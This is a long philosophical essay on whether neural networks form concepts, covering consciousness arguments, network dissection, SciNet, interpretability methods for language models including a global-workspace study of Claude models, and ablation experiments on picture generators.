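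Boge calls this stance reasonable but adds that one may reject it. If unconscious states must be able to become conscious to count as representations, the representation of "r" may not count, since its owner may never be able to think about it. Psychologists would also have to redescribe much of their work without speaking of representations. Requiring only that the owner be conscious in some way avoids that problem, but then it is unclear why her being conscious should make the difference for a state that never affects her conscious thinking.

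### Whether anything in a network has content

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a separate doubt by denying that anything in an AI system has semantic content, which philosophers often require of mental representations. Boge explains content in terms of conditions of satisfaction. A state with content specifies a way the world could be but might not be. The belief that there is milk in the fridge, for example, is false if the fridge is empty. Tree rings also carry information, since their number varies with the tree's age, but a missing ring does not make them false.

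Suppose a hidden unit that usually activates for trees activates for a lamp post. It may have misrepresented the lamp post as a tree, or it may have correctly registered something the two share, such as a vertical pole. If only a researcher's label for the unit makes this a mistake, the content comes from the researcher. Boge thinks it is a subtle question whether Brooks's verdict still holds, because newer interpretation methods do seem to reveal content. The doubt about meanings that observers supply applies to those methods too.

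Several theories try to explain content without appealing to consciousness. The encyclopedia entry describes a leading one, on which a concept refers to birds, for example, because natural selection or learning preserved a pattern of behaviour that worked by responding to birds. A similar account could apply to the hidden unit. If training preserved the unit's effects because they reduced errors on pictures of trees, its response to the lamp post would be a mistake by a standard that did not come from an observer. If such a theory is right, Searle, McGinn and Kriegel are wrong about where aboutness comes from, and Brooks's doubt does not apply to all trained networks.

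In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) go further than Brooks and reject reading a network's activations as representations of outside things. Engineers often reuse the activations of one layer for another task and call them a representation of the picture. Beckmann and colleagues reply that this is a representation for the engineer. They add that it belongs to one particular picture rather than to a general property, and that nobody can recover the picture exactly from it. Requiring exact recovery is too strict, since nobody could reconstruct a particular dog from a person's concept of dogs either. More importantly, they also object to talk of inner symbols in accounts of the human mind. Their view therefore gives no reason to credit people with representations and deny them to networks, a contrast the argument from consciousness requires.

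### Which kind of consciousness the argument needs

So far "consciousness" has covered two things that the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as tasting coffee or having a headache. Access consciousness is defined by function, and a state has it if its content is freely available for reasoning and for the direct control of action, including verbal report. Block worried that experimenters who asked people to report what they had seen were measuring access while believing they were measuring experience.

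The argument against crediting networks with conscious representation has to be about experience. If it were only about access, meaning a state's availability for reasoning and report, it would add nothing to the definition of a proxy, because that availability is part of the state's causal role. A network state without access would lack some of the roles of a concept, and experiments could show this without reference to consciousness. The LaMDA dispute was also about experience, since the engineer claimed that the chatbot could feel.

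This makes the argument harder to refute and harder to support. A test of what a state does can't settle whether there is anything it is like to be in that state, unless the two are connected. Some philosophers and scientists, including Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, hold that consciousness is nothing more than access. On their view, evidence of access in a network is evidence against the premise that networks are not known to be conscious. For those who side with Block, the same evidence leaves most of the question open.

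### A search for access in language models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, is the most detailed study yet of access in a language model. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The researchers asked whether Anthropic's Claude models contain anything that works similarly, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

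A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers that successive layers read and update. The researchers wanted to find the patterns in this list that the model is ready to turn into words. Their method measures how a small change at one layer affects the output. In the small network that compares two colours, raising an active h₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, so the rate of change is 1. For a language model, the researchers calculated the rates for all the numbers in a layer at once:

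J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand sample texts. The model's last step turns the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Combining that step with J_ℓ gives a direction for each token, which is a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one text only because of something peculiar to that text. Typically only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the J-space is the set of patterns that can be built from so few of them.

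Since the method selects patterns by their effect on words, some connection with verbal report is unsurprising. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was prominent just before the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". A less predictable result came from a test in which the researchers obtained patterns for various concepts by another method and divided each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5 percent.

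The same directions also affected reasoning that the model never wrote out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, and replacing it with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these replacements made the matching new answer the most likely one in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain a trace of "8", so the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer.

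One experiment resembles the imagined triangle. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the directions for "nine" and then "seven" became active at successive layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. A model can therefore do a calculation that does not appear in its output, and the result is in a form that the model can report, which is evidence of availability. Like Boge's example, the experiment leaves open whether experience would contribute anything more.

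### Information used without access

The study also found something much like the difference between tacit and accessible representation. The model read short passages whose language was obvious but unstated. For one Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, so it must have been relying on information about the language outside the swapped directions. The pattern was similar across all eight passages.

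In another test, line length entered the J-space only when the model was asked about it. To continue text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. Number words were almost absent from the J-space while the model did this, and altering them did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, number words appeared, and altering them changed the answer. This is good evidence that language models can use information without being able to report it from the same state. It supports the reply from tacit representation as far as function is concerned, because the line count guides behaviour much as a person's tacit representations do. It cannot answer Searle, because it does not show what, if anything, makes the count *about* the line.

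The evidence that the J-space serves as a common resource is weaker. If the J-space does serve this role, replacing "France" with "China" should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. It did in that example. But across 192 such replacements with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in only 76. Doubling the strength of the replacement raised this to 101. Replacements worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that their directions for number words may not match the states the model uses.

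The researchers acknowledge other limits. The method finds only concepts whose name is a single token. It produces an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be active without any sign of how the model relates them. Some of the lists make no sense to people. The researchers also do not know what causes a state to enter the J-space, which a full account of access would have to explain.

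### States planted in a model

LaMDA's descriptions of its feelings did not show whether they depended on any inner state that they described. One way to test for such dependence is to plant a state in a model and see whether the model reports it. Adapting an earlier experiment of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected. While the model processed the question, they added the direction for a concept, such as "lightning". In a test with 100 concepts, the model named the planted one in most trials. It did not produce the word earlier in its answer, so the planted state did not simply force the model to say it. Planting the part of a concept's pattern outside the J-space seldom led to a report, even at several times the strength.

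The report therefore depended on the planted state, the connection that was missing in LaMDA's case. But naming a planted concept is different from noticing that someone planted it. When the researchers planted nothing and began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely continuation was "elephant". The direction for "elephant" had been active while the model read the question, so the answer reflected a real internal state but was still false as a claim about an implanted thought. The researchers also took their measurement at the point where the answer was due to name a concept. This measures which concept the model names once it gets that far, but is weak evidence of how reliably it can tell an implanted thought from none.

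A correct report also does not require experience. If someone tampers with a fuel tank's sensor to make the gauge show a full tank, the reading depends on a planted state, but the gauge experiences nothing. The model is far more flexible than a gauge because it can also reason with the concept, but this flexibility is still a matter of access, meaning that the concept is available for reasoning and report.

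In a further experiment, the researchers asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness and, at each token, removed the ten strongest J-space directions in some of the middle layers. The models still wrote coherently, but in a detached, mechanical style. Other disturbances of the same size had little effect. The style changed in the same way when the models described an imaginary person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The result shows that these states help a model write about experience, whoever the experience is attributed to. It does not show that the models had experience and lost it.

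### From access to experience

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and their essays appeared together as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inside of language models, reported reproducing the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so they are probably not peculiar to Claude. He was convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but the paper did not much change his mind about consciousness.

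The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, were more impressed. They hold that being conscious of information is the same thing as having it enter the workspace, and they expect the supposed further problem of experience to dissolve. Their first draft asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing switch that marks entry into the workspace in brains. Later analyses by the Anthropic team provided some. When the researchers fed a model a blend of two country names, activity in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through the layers it settled on one country or the other. Even so, Dehaene and Naccache list large differences between models and people: a model has no body, no lasting memory of past episodes, and hardly any activity of its own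 without input.

In their essay, the AI consciousness researchers Patrick Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are more cautious about the paper's findings. They accept that some states are specially available for reasoning and report. They see signs, but no proof, that these states form a single connected stream, and they note that the separate specialised modules described by workspace theory have not been found. They consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the internal workings of language models, but they think the results should only modestly raise the probability that these models have experiences. Workspace theory grew out of comparisons between conscious and unconscious states in people, who are alive and have bodies in both cases. If life or a body is necessary for experience, such comparisons would not reveal it, and a machine could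 have a workspace without having experiences.

Boge's premise that there is little evidence of consciousness in networks seems no longer true of access consciousness in large language models, but still defensible for experience, which is the kind his argument needs. Anyone who agrees with Dehaene and Naccache that experience is not a further kind of consciousness beyond access should conclude that the argument is now much weaker for these models. It is no weaker for the picture generator with the "tree" state, because that network cannot produce a verbal report and nobody has shown that its state is available for anything except making pictures.

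## Studies that match internal activity to human concepts

To test whether a network state plays the role of a concept, researchers first need a candidate state. They usually find one by recording the network's activity on many inputs and looking for a state that becomes active mainly when a particular concept applies. The researchers who found the "tree" units in the picture generator did this with a version of network dissection, which some of them had developed a year earlier for networks that classify pictures.

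### Scoring hidden units against labelled pictures

Most of these classifiers were convolutional networks, in which a hidden unit checks every part of a picture for the same pattern and so has a grid of activations, one for each position. A unit that responds to treetops has high activations wherever the picture shows a treetop. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these grids with a large collection of pictures labelled for colours, textures, materials, scenes, objects and parts of objects. Most labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

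For each hidden unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the picture and mark every pixel as active or inactive, depending on whether it reaches the threshold. This gives a binary map.
4. For each concept, compare the active pixels with the concept's mask, which consists of the pixels with that label, and calculate the intersection over union (IoU).
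5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The formula for the score is

IoU = shared pixels / (active pixels + labelled pixels − shared pixels)

Suppose a unit has 200 active pixels, 300 pixels are labelled "tree", and 120 pixels are in both groups. The two groups together cover 200 + 300 − 120 = 380 pixels, so the score is 120/380, or about 0.32. The 80 active pixels that are not on trees and the 180 tree pixels that the unit misses both lower the score. The real calculation adds up the pixels over all relevant pictures before dividing. Boge describes the threshold as one that a unit exceeds in half a percent of the pictures, but Bau and colleagues count positions, so a unit may be active somewhere in many more pictures.

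The cut-off of 0.04 is low. In the example, 20 shared pixels would be enough, because 20/480 is about 0.042. The unit would then count as a tree detector even though 180 of its 200 active pixels were on something else. However, the activation threshold also makes high scores hard to reach. If a unit is active in 0.5 percent of the pixels and trees cover 5 percent, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel is on a tree. Active pixels scattered at random would score about 0.005. A score of 0.04 can therefore be far above chance and still indicate a poor match. Bau and colleagues say that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other.

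The researchers applied the method to AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. Colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and detectors for objects and their parts were more common in the fifth. To check the labels, the researchers showed people the picture regions that activated each unit most and asked whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The table covers a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Its last two columns cover only the units for which raters had accepted a human-written description.

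| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human descriptions accepted by a second group | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Even in the fifth layer, raters rejected more than a quarter of the automatic labels for units that people had been able to describe.

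Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Earlier work had suggested that the two are equally easy to interpret. In the small network that compares two colours, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference, and adjusting the output weights to compensate, would leave the network's answers unchanged. This mixing would even improve the match with *different*, because the sum is active for every pair that differs, while each original unit is active for only one such pair. But when the researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, which mixes them without losing information, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent.

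The matches with single units are therefore not just a chance result of checking so many units and concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, reaches the same conclusion. But the rotated layer supports the same classifications as the original, so a network doesn't need units that match concepts to classify well. A search of single units could therefore miss a proxy spread over a whole layer.

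### Recovering the constants of a pendulum

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) presents SciNet, a network modelled on a physicist who watches a system, writes down a few quantities and then answers questions from the notes alone. An encoder compresses the observations into a handful of hidden units, called latent units, which leaves few units to search for physical concepts. A decoder then answers a question using only the question and the activations of these units.

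One of the tasks involved a simulated pendulum whose swings gradually die down. Its position x obeys the equation

mẍ = −κx − bẋ

where ẋ is the velocity, ẍ the acceleration and m the mass. The spring constant κ determines how strongly the pendulum is pulled back towards the middle, and the damping constant b how strongly its motion is slowed. Every simulation used a mass of 1 kg and the same starting position, while κ varied between 5 and 10 and b between 0.5 and 1. For κ = 5 and b = 0.5, a full swing takes about 2.8 seconds, and after 10 seconds the swings have shrunk to about 8 percent of their original size. Someone who knows the two constants can calculate the position at any moment.

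The encoder received 50 positions from the first five seconds, and the question was where the pendulum would be at some moment in the first ten seconds. After training on 95,000 simulations, SciNet's typical error was below 2 percent of the initial amplitude. The researchers had given it three latent units, one more than necessary, and plotted each unit's activation against the two constants, b and κ. One unit's activation changed almost linearly with b and another's with κ, and each hardly changed with the other constant. The third unit's activation stayed nearly constant.

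Iten and colleagues did not give SciNet the concepts of damping or a spring constant, but they made it easier for the constants to end up in separate units. They varied κ and b independently, and their loss function penalised latent units for carrying overlapping information. They acknowledge that separating quantities that are correlated in the data would require further criteria.

The match also became visible because the researchers knew to compare the latent units with constants that physicists already use. Someone who had never heard of damping would have seen an activation that varied between simulations, but wouldn't have known what it tracked. The idle unit would still have suggested that two numbers are enough to describe the pendulum. In another task, SciNet predicted measurements on qubits, the basic units of quantum computers. Its error fell as it was given more latent units,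 up to two for one qubit and six for a pair, the numbers that quantum theory gives. Researchers can count quantities this way without a hypothesis about what they are, but the count doesn't identify them.

Even with the right hypothesis, a researcher may have to look at several units at once. When SciNet had to predict the positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, its two latent units stored mixtures of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Plotting one unit against one angle would not have shown this clearly. The unit that encodes a concept, and whether its activation rises or falls with the concept's value, can also change whenever a network is retrained. *Joint Parameter Discovery and Generative Modeling of Dynamic Systems* (2021) compared two networks of the same kind as SciNet on a pendulum of varying length, and found that one encoded the length in its first latent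 unit and the other in its third.

### Matching in language models

Network dissection compared single units with a fixed list of labels, and SciNet had only a few latent units to examine. A large language model has far too many units to plot by hand, and most of them don't match just one concept. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods researchers use instead. Feldhus and Kopf write that a single unit, usually called a neuron in these models, often activates for several unrelated kinds of text. The common explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so it encodes each feature as a combination of neurons.

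Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the activations of the language model. Like SciNet, it has an encoder and a decoder, but the layer between them is much wider than the input. Training keeps nearly all the units in this wide layer at zero for any given text. In simplified form, the result is

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

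where h is the model's list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern across its neurons, and each f is a number for how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers call the patterns features and try to match them, rather than the neurons, to concepts.

If two neurons both have an activation of 2, the cause could be two features that each drive one neuron or one feature that drives both. A sparse autoencoder favours the single feature because its training rewards using few features. This is a reasonable guess if each concept is relevant to only a few sentences, as most are, but the activations alone do not show that it is right. Feldhus and Kopf also report recent criticism, including a 2025 result by Smith and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers, each trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen concept in a model's activations.

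Researchers can also let a language model write the labels. Bills and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, which others later extended to sparse autoencoders. One model receives passages that strongly activate a neuron and describes what they have in common, such as "legal clauses". Another model then reads only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word of other text. The description gets a high score if these predictions correlate with the real activations. Unlike network dissection, this method doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. But only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons that Bills and colleagues labelled in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A low score may mean that the description was bad or that the neuron has no single meaning, and a high score may partly reflect the skill of the model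 that made the predictions.

The method that Gurnee and colleagues used on Claude models in 2026 labels a pattern by the words it makes the model more likely to produce, so the match already gives some information about the pattern's effects.

### A comparison with human judgements of similarity

Another approach is to test whether a model's states are related to each other as people's concepts are. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model is given a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to supply the word, "moon". Each prompt began with examples of descriptions paired with the right words. The main model was LLaMA3-70B, an open language model, and most of the concepts were everyday objects from the THINGS database. The model gave exactly the right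 word in 79.5 percent of cases after one example and in 89.5 percent after 24.

The researchers also checked whether the model was simply copying. They gave it a description with a meaningless label, such as a random string, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the proper word instead.

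For each concept, Xu and colleagues recorded the model's internal state after it had read the description, then calculated how similar the states for different concepts were. They compared the results with two sets of human judgements. In the first, people rated how similar pairs of concepts are. The researchers measured agreement with these ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's states put the pairs in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In the second, people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. To get the model's choice, the researchers found the two most similar states and took the remaining object as the odd one out.

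| Source of the similarities | Rank correlation with human ratings | Same odd one out as people |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B, with examples | 0.776 | 52.4% |
| DeConf, one list of numbers per word sense | 0.513 | 49.7% |
| FastText, one list of numbers per word | 0.464 | 43.5% |

Guessing would match the human choice in a third of the triplets. The language model has a large advantage on the ratings but leads DeConf by less than three percentage points on the triplets. A perfect score was impossible because people sometimes disagree about the odd one out. The triplets are still a demanding comparison because people judged pictures, while the model learned only from text.

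The states were also fairly stable. The pattern of similarities among the concepts after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. The modest account requires concepts to be stable across contexts. The team also tested 66 other language models, and those with patterns closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on language and reasoning tasks (a rank correlation of 0.83). This does not show that the shared pattern causes the better performance, because larger models trained on more text are likely both to have closer patterns and to do better on the tasks.

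Unlike network dissection, such a comparison does not depend on single units, because a rotation changes what each unit responds to but not the distances and angles between whole patterns. However, Xu and colleagues calculated the similarity judgements from the language model's states, and the model did not make them itself. Their result shows that the states contain much of the information needed to judge similarity as people do, but not that the model would use this information if asked to judge similarity.

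### Whether the matches show that networks form concepts

Buckner thinks networks form categories through a process he calls "transformational abstraction". He uses it to explain how a mind could get from particular examples to general categories, as empiricist philosophers said it must. López-Rubio thinks visual concepts emerge because they are useful intermediate steps, and he draws directly on network dissection and the later study of the picture generator to support this view.

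Some results from network dissection support this explanation. AlexNet had more object detectors after training on scenes than after training on single objects, which makes sense if recognising a bedroom involves recognising beds and lamps. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colours as input. When Bau and colleagues reused each network's fifth layer, or its equivalent, to recognise human actions, networks with more object detectors also tended to do better, although the best network did not have the most object detectors.

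Freiesleben points out that Buckner and López-Rubio claim less than people sometimes suppose. Buckner does not say that the abstractions are human concepts or that single units store them. López-Rubio leaves open whether the categories meet objective standards of correctness and warns that people's expectations may affect what they see in a unit. Both philosophers can therefore accept that many individual labels are wrong.

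In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz raises a more basic problem about labels. Researchers identify a concept from a limited set of examples, and several concepts can fit the same examples. Räz discusses a network that learned to classify scenes and had a unit for aeroplanes. The unit helped it recognise airfields and hangars, although "airplane" was not one of its possible answers. A unit that is active wherever people see an aeroplane may instead be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz compares this to W. V. O. Quine's argument that pointing at things cannot settle what a word refers to.

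Network dissection sometimes labelled a unit differently from people. People labelled one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer "windows", while the method labelled it "chequered". The method labelled another unit "crosswalk", where people had written "horizontal lines". Using a fixed list of labels adds to the problem, because the best match may be wrong if the right concept is missing. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

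SciNet has the same problem, even though its match is much closer. A pendulum with κ = 5, b = 0.5 and a mass of 1 kg moves exactly like one with κ = 10, b = 1 and a mass of 2 kg, so positions alone can be used to work out κ/m but not κ. The latent unit seems to track the spring constant only because the mass was always 1 kg. It might instead track the frequency of the swing, which is roughly √κ here. Between κ = 5 and κ = 10, the square root rises from 2.24 to 3.16 and is 2.74 at the midpoint, where a straight line would give 2.70, so the two would be hard to tell apart on a plot. Iten and colleagues describe the stored quantity as the frequency in one place and as the spring constant in another.

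Räz suggests combining independent methods, which are unlikely to make the same mistake, and testing them on artificial data in which the intermediate concepts are also labelled. Artificial data can also include cases where rival interpretations give different answers, such as shiny tubes that are not aeroplanes. These steps rule out some interpretations but still leave more than one. A child's first uses of "dog" also fit many categories, yet nobody concludes that the child has no concept. Räz's argument therefore weakens confident claims about which concept a network has learned much more than it weakens the claim that the network has learned one.

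### Whether single units hold the concepts

Freiesleben separates the question of whether networks learn human concepts from the question of where they store them. On the first question, he notes that engineers routinely reuse part of a trained network for another task with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only quirks of its original pictures. This leaves open whether the reusable features are human concepts. To address that, he relies on Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors. Researchers collect pictures with and without, say, red objects, and find the direction in a layer's activations that best separates the two groups. They then measure whether moving the activations in that direction would change the network's prediction. Red mattered for the prediction "fire engine". This method also has Räz's problem. If basketballs are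 the only orange things in the pictures, the direction for "basketball" may really be for "orange". Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts along with features for which people have no concept.

He does not believe that single units hold human concepts. Bau and colleagues' best displayed matches score about 0.3, slightly worse than the invented tree unit above, and he finds no justification for their cut-off of 0.04. Even in ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of the units pass it. Only about a quarter of the concepts have any matching unit, while "airplane" has up to 37. He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who found that networks can perform better if training discourages units from responding selectively to one class.

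The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the method's threshold limits how high a score can be. The 37 units for "airplane" are stronger evidence. If each were the network's concept of an aeroplane, the network would have 37 such concepts. The units could instead respond to different views or parts of aeroplanes, or jointly make up a single state. Räz would probably not object to this, since he too says that networks spread concepts over many units and even several layers. It is also compatible with Boge's view, because a proxy can be a pattern across many units.

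### Why a match leaves the causal role open

A match shows what activates a state but not what effect the state has. The match can be perfect even if the state has no effect, as with h₁ in the small network once its outgoing weight is zero. Boge nevertheless attributes SciNet's success to proxies for the damping and spring constants. In support, he imagines an experiment on a different network, which classified simulated particle collisions. He expects that if researchers could match that network's units to physical quantities, as they did with SciNet's, switching off the relevant units would impair the network as much as removing the corresponding information from its data did.

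It is safe to assume that SciNet's matched units affect its predictions, because the decoder gets information about a particular pendulum only through the latent units. Its predictions could not be accurate for pendulums with different constants unless these units affected them. How the decoder uses the two numbers is unknown. It may do something equivalent to solving the pendulum equation, or it may have fitted a function that works only for constants in the training range.

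A unit in an ordinary classifier is one of hundreds in its layer, and the network may be able to reach the same answer without it. An "airplane" unit might help the network recognise hangars, or it might be a by-product of processing the shapes and colours of aeroplanes, with no influence on the answer. Its score would be the same in both cases. Feldhus and Kopf see a growing demand for causal evaluation in language model research for a similar reason, since a description based on the texts that activate a feature may not predict how the feature affects the output. Measuring that effect requires an intervention such as ablation, in which researchers set the activations to zero and compare the network's answers before and after.

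## Experiments that remove or change the internal state

An intervention tests a state's effects directly by changing the state while keeping the input the same. If a generated picture loses its trees when someone sets twenty units to zero, those units must have contributed to the trees, because nothing else differed between the two runs. Neuroscientists can rarely do this to a person, but anyone who has a network's program can overwrite an activation and rerun the same input.

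### Switching off the tree units

Bau and colleagues ran this experiment on their generator of church pictures. Everything in the finished picture has to pass through the layer they studied, so that layer must contain the information about trees. They wanted to know whether the trees depend almost entirely on a small group of units in that layer.

Generated pictures come without labels, so the researchers used a second network, trained on labelled photographs, to mark the pixels that showed trees. They then scored how well each unit matched those pixels, much as in network dissection. The scores were again modest. In a network that generated dining rooms, one of the clearer units matched tables with a score of 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint.

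To measure what a set of units does, they made the same picture twice. In one version they forced the units to zero, and in the other to a high value typical of places with trees. The average causal effect on trees is

effect = (share of tree pixels with units on − share with units off) / usual share of tree pixels

If trees usually cover 10 percent of the pixels, but cover 20 percent with the units on and 4 percent with them off, the effect is (20 − 4)/10, or 1.6. Dividing by the usual share makes the effect on trees comparable with the effect on rarer things, such as doors.

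The layer has 512 units, so there are more than 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, too many to try. The researchers instead gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to intervene on it. They adjusted the weights step by step to increase the effect, while penalizing large weights, and took the 20 units with the highest weights.

Boge says that switching off the tree units produces fewer and fewer trees, but the experiment measures the area covered by trees, which falls when a tree shrinks as well as when one vanishes. Failures to remove an object are harder to interpret. Windows in bedrooms were as difficult to remove as chairs in conference rooms, and in some scenes similar-looking objects such as paintings appeared where windows had been. Other units may have made up for the loss, so an object that remains after 20 units are switched off might still normally depend on them.

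The door units had produced doors on buildings but not in the sky, and the researchers also traced their effect through the later layers. The change grew through most of these layers and was larger on buildings than near trees or sky. The effect of the same state therefore depended on the rest of the picture, so tests of its causal role have to cover many surroundings.

### The comparison with Alzheimer's disease

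Boge compares these experiments with the loss of concepts in people. He quotes a 2012 text by Salmon on patients with Alzheimer's disease, who do worse than healthy people at naming pictures, sorting them, matching words to them and defining words. A patient who misses an item in one task is also likely to miss it in the others. Boge infers that the disease destroys particular concepts, and he imagines an evil neuroscientist who could do the same on purpose by blocking selected activity in a healthy brain.

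The item-by-item pattern makes it reasonable to speak of a lost concept. A patient who can't name a picture of a saw but still sorts it with the hammers has probably lost only the word. The picture generator only makes pictures, so nobody can check whether it has lost *tree* in other tasks too. Leaving out the foliage doesn't show that the concept is lost, because a painter with a hand injury might do the same while still knowing what a tree is.

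In another respect, the generator provides cleaner evidence than the patients do. Alzheimer's disease damages much of the brain, and no one can reverse the damage to see whether the lost items return. Bau and colleagues could restore the units and check that the buildings had stayed intact.

Researchers can run something closer to the clinical test on a language model, because it can answer different kinds of questions about one item, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China". A state that affected only one of the answers would be a poor candidate for the concept of a country.

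Boge uses the comparison only to support the idea that concepts have causal roles which an intervention can reveal. He says it does not explain why the generator's states should count as mere proxies, and he uses the generator's mistakes to explain that.

### Units that produce smudges

Some generated pictures of bedrooms contained vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges. To find the units responsible, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit in one layer. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units, out of 512, whose pictures had obvious flaws. The researchers then switched off these units and compared the results with the original pictures and with pictures made after switching off 20 random units.

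| Pictures | Distance from real photographs | Judged more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | |
| 20 flaw-producing units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real pictures. A lower value is better. The researchers calculated it on pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the average improvement over all the generator's pictures would be smaller. The comparison with random units still shows that the improvement came from switching off these particular units.

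Boge argues that a person would never learn to connect *bed* with *greyish-violet smudge*, and that if smudges are as meaningful to the generator as beds are, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it. He thinks the generator has learned correlations between sets of pixels and has no semantic net. He considers it a stretch to say that it has also acquired the concept *greyish-violet smudge*, since correlations between pixels explain the smudges just as well.

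A better answer is that one part of the generator is faulty. Some people see zigzags during a migraine, and this doesn't cast doubt on their concept of a bed. Bau and colleagues' results favour this answer. They report that switching off the 20 units removed the flaws and left the unflawed pixels unchanged. If the generator had needed these units to make beds, switching them off should have damaged the beds too.

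The "bed" state might instead trigger the smudges. An experimenter could test this by switching off the bed units and checking whether the smudges disappear along with the beds, but Bau and colleagues do not report such a test. Boge suggests that smudges may also accompany beds in ordinary photographs, hidden from people under other patterns. If so, removing the smudges should have made the generated pictures less like photographs, but the measured distance between the two fell by more than a third. This result is not decisive, because the measure might not detect such a faint pattern.

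The person with a migraine can tell that the zigzags are not part of the room, but the generator cannot treat a smudge as a mistake once training is over, so people had to find the faulty units. On the modest account a concept is revisable, so this difference supports calling the generator's states proxies. It gives much less support to the claim that nothing in the generator has meaning. The dispute is about what the learned state can do, so it does not help to say that the generator has learned "only" correlations. Children also learn what beds are partly from what tends to go together.

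### Giving a network more or less information

Physicists often study what a network has learned by changing its data rather than its internal states. Boge relies on two such studies to connect the success of deep networks with proxies for physical concepts.

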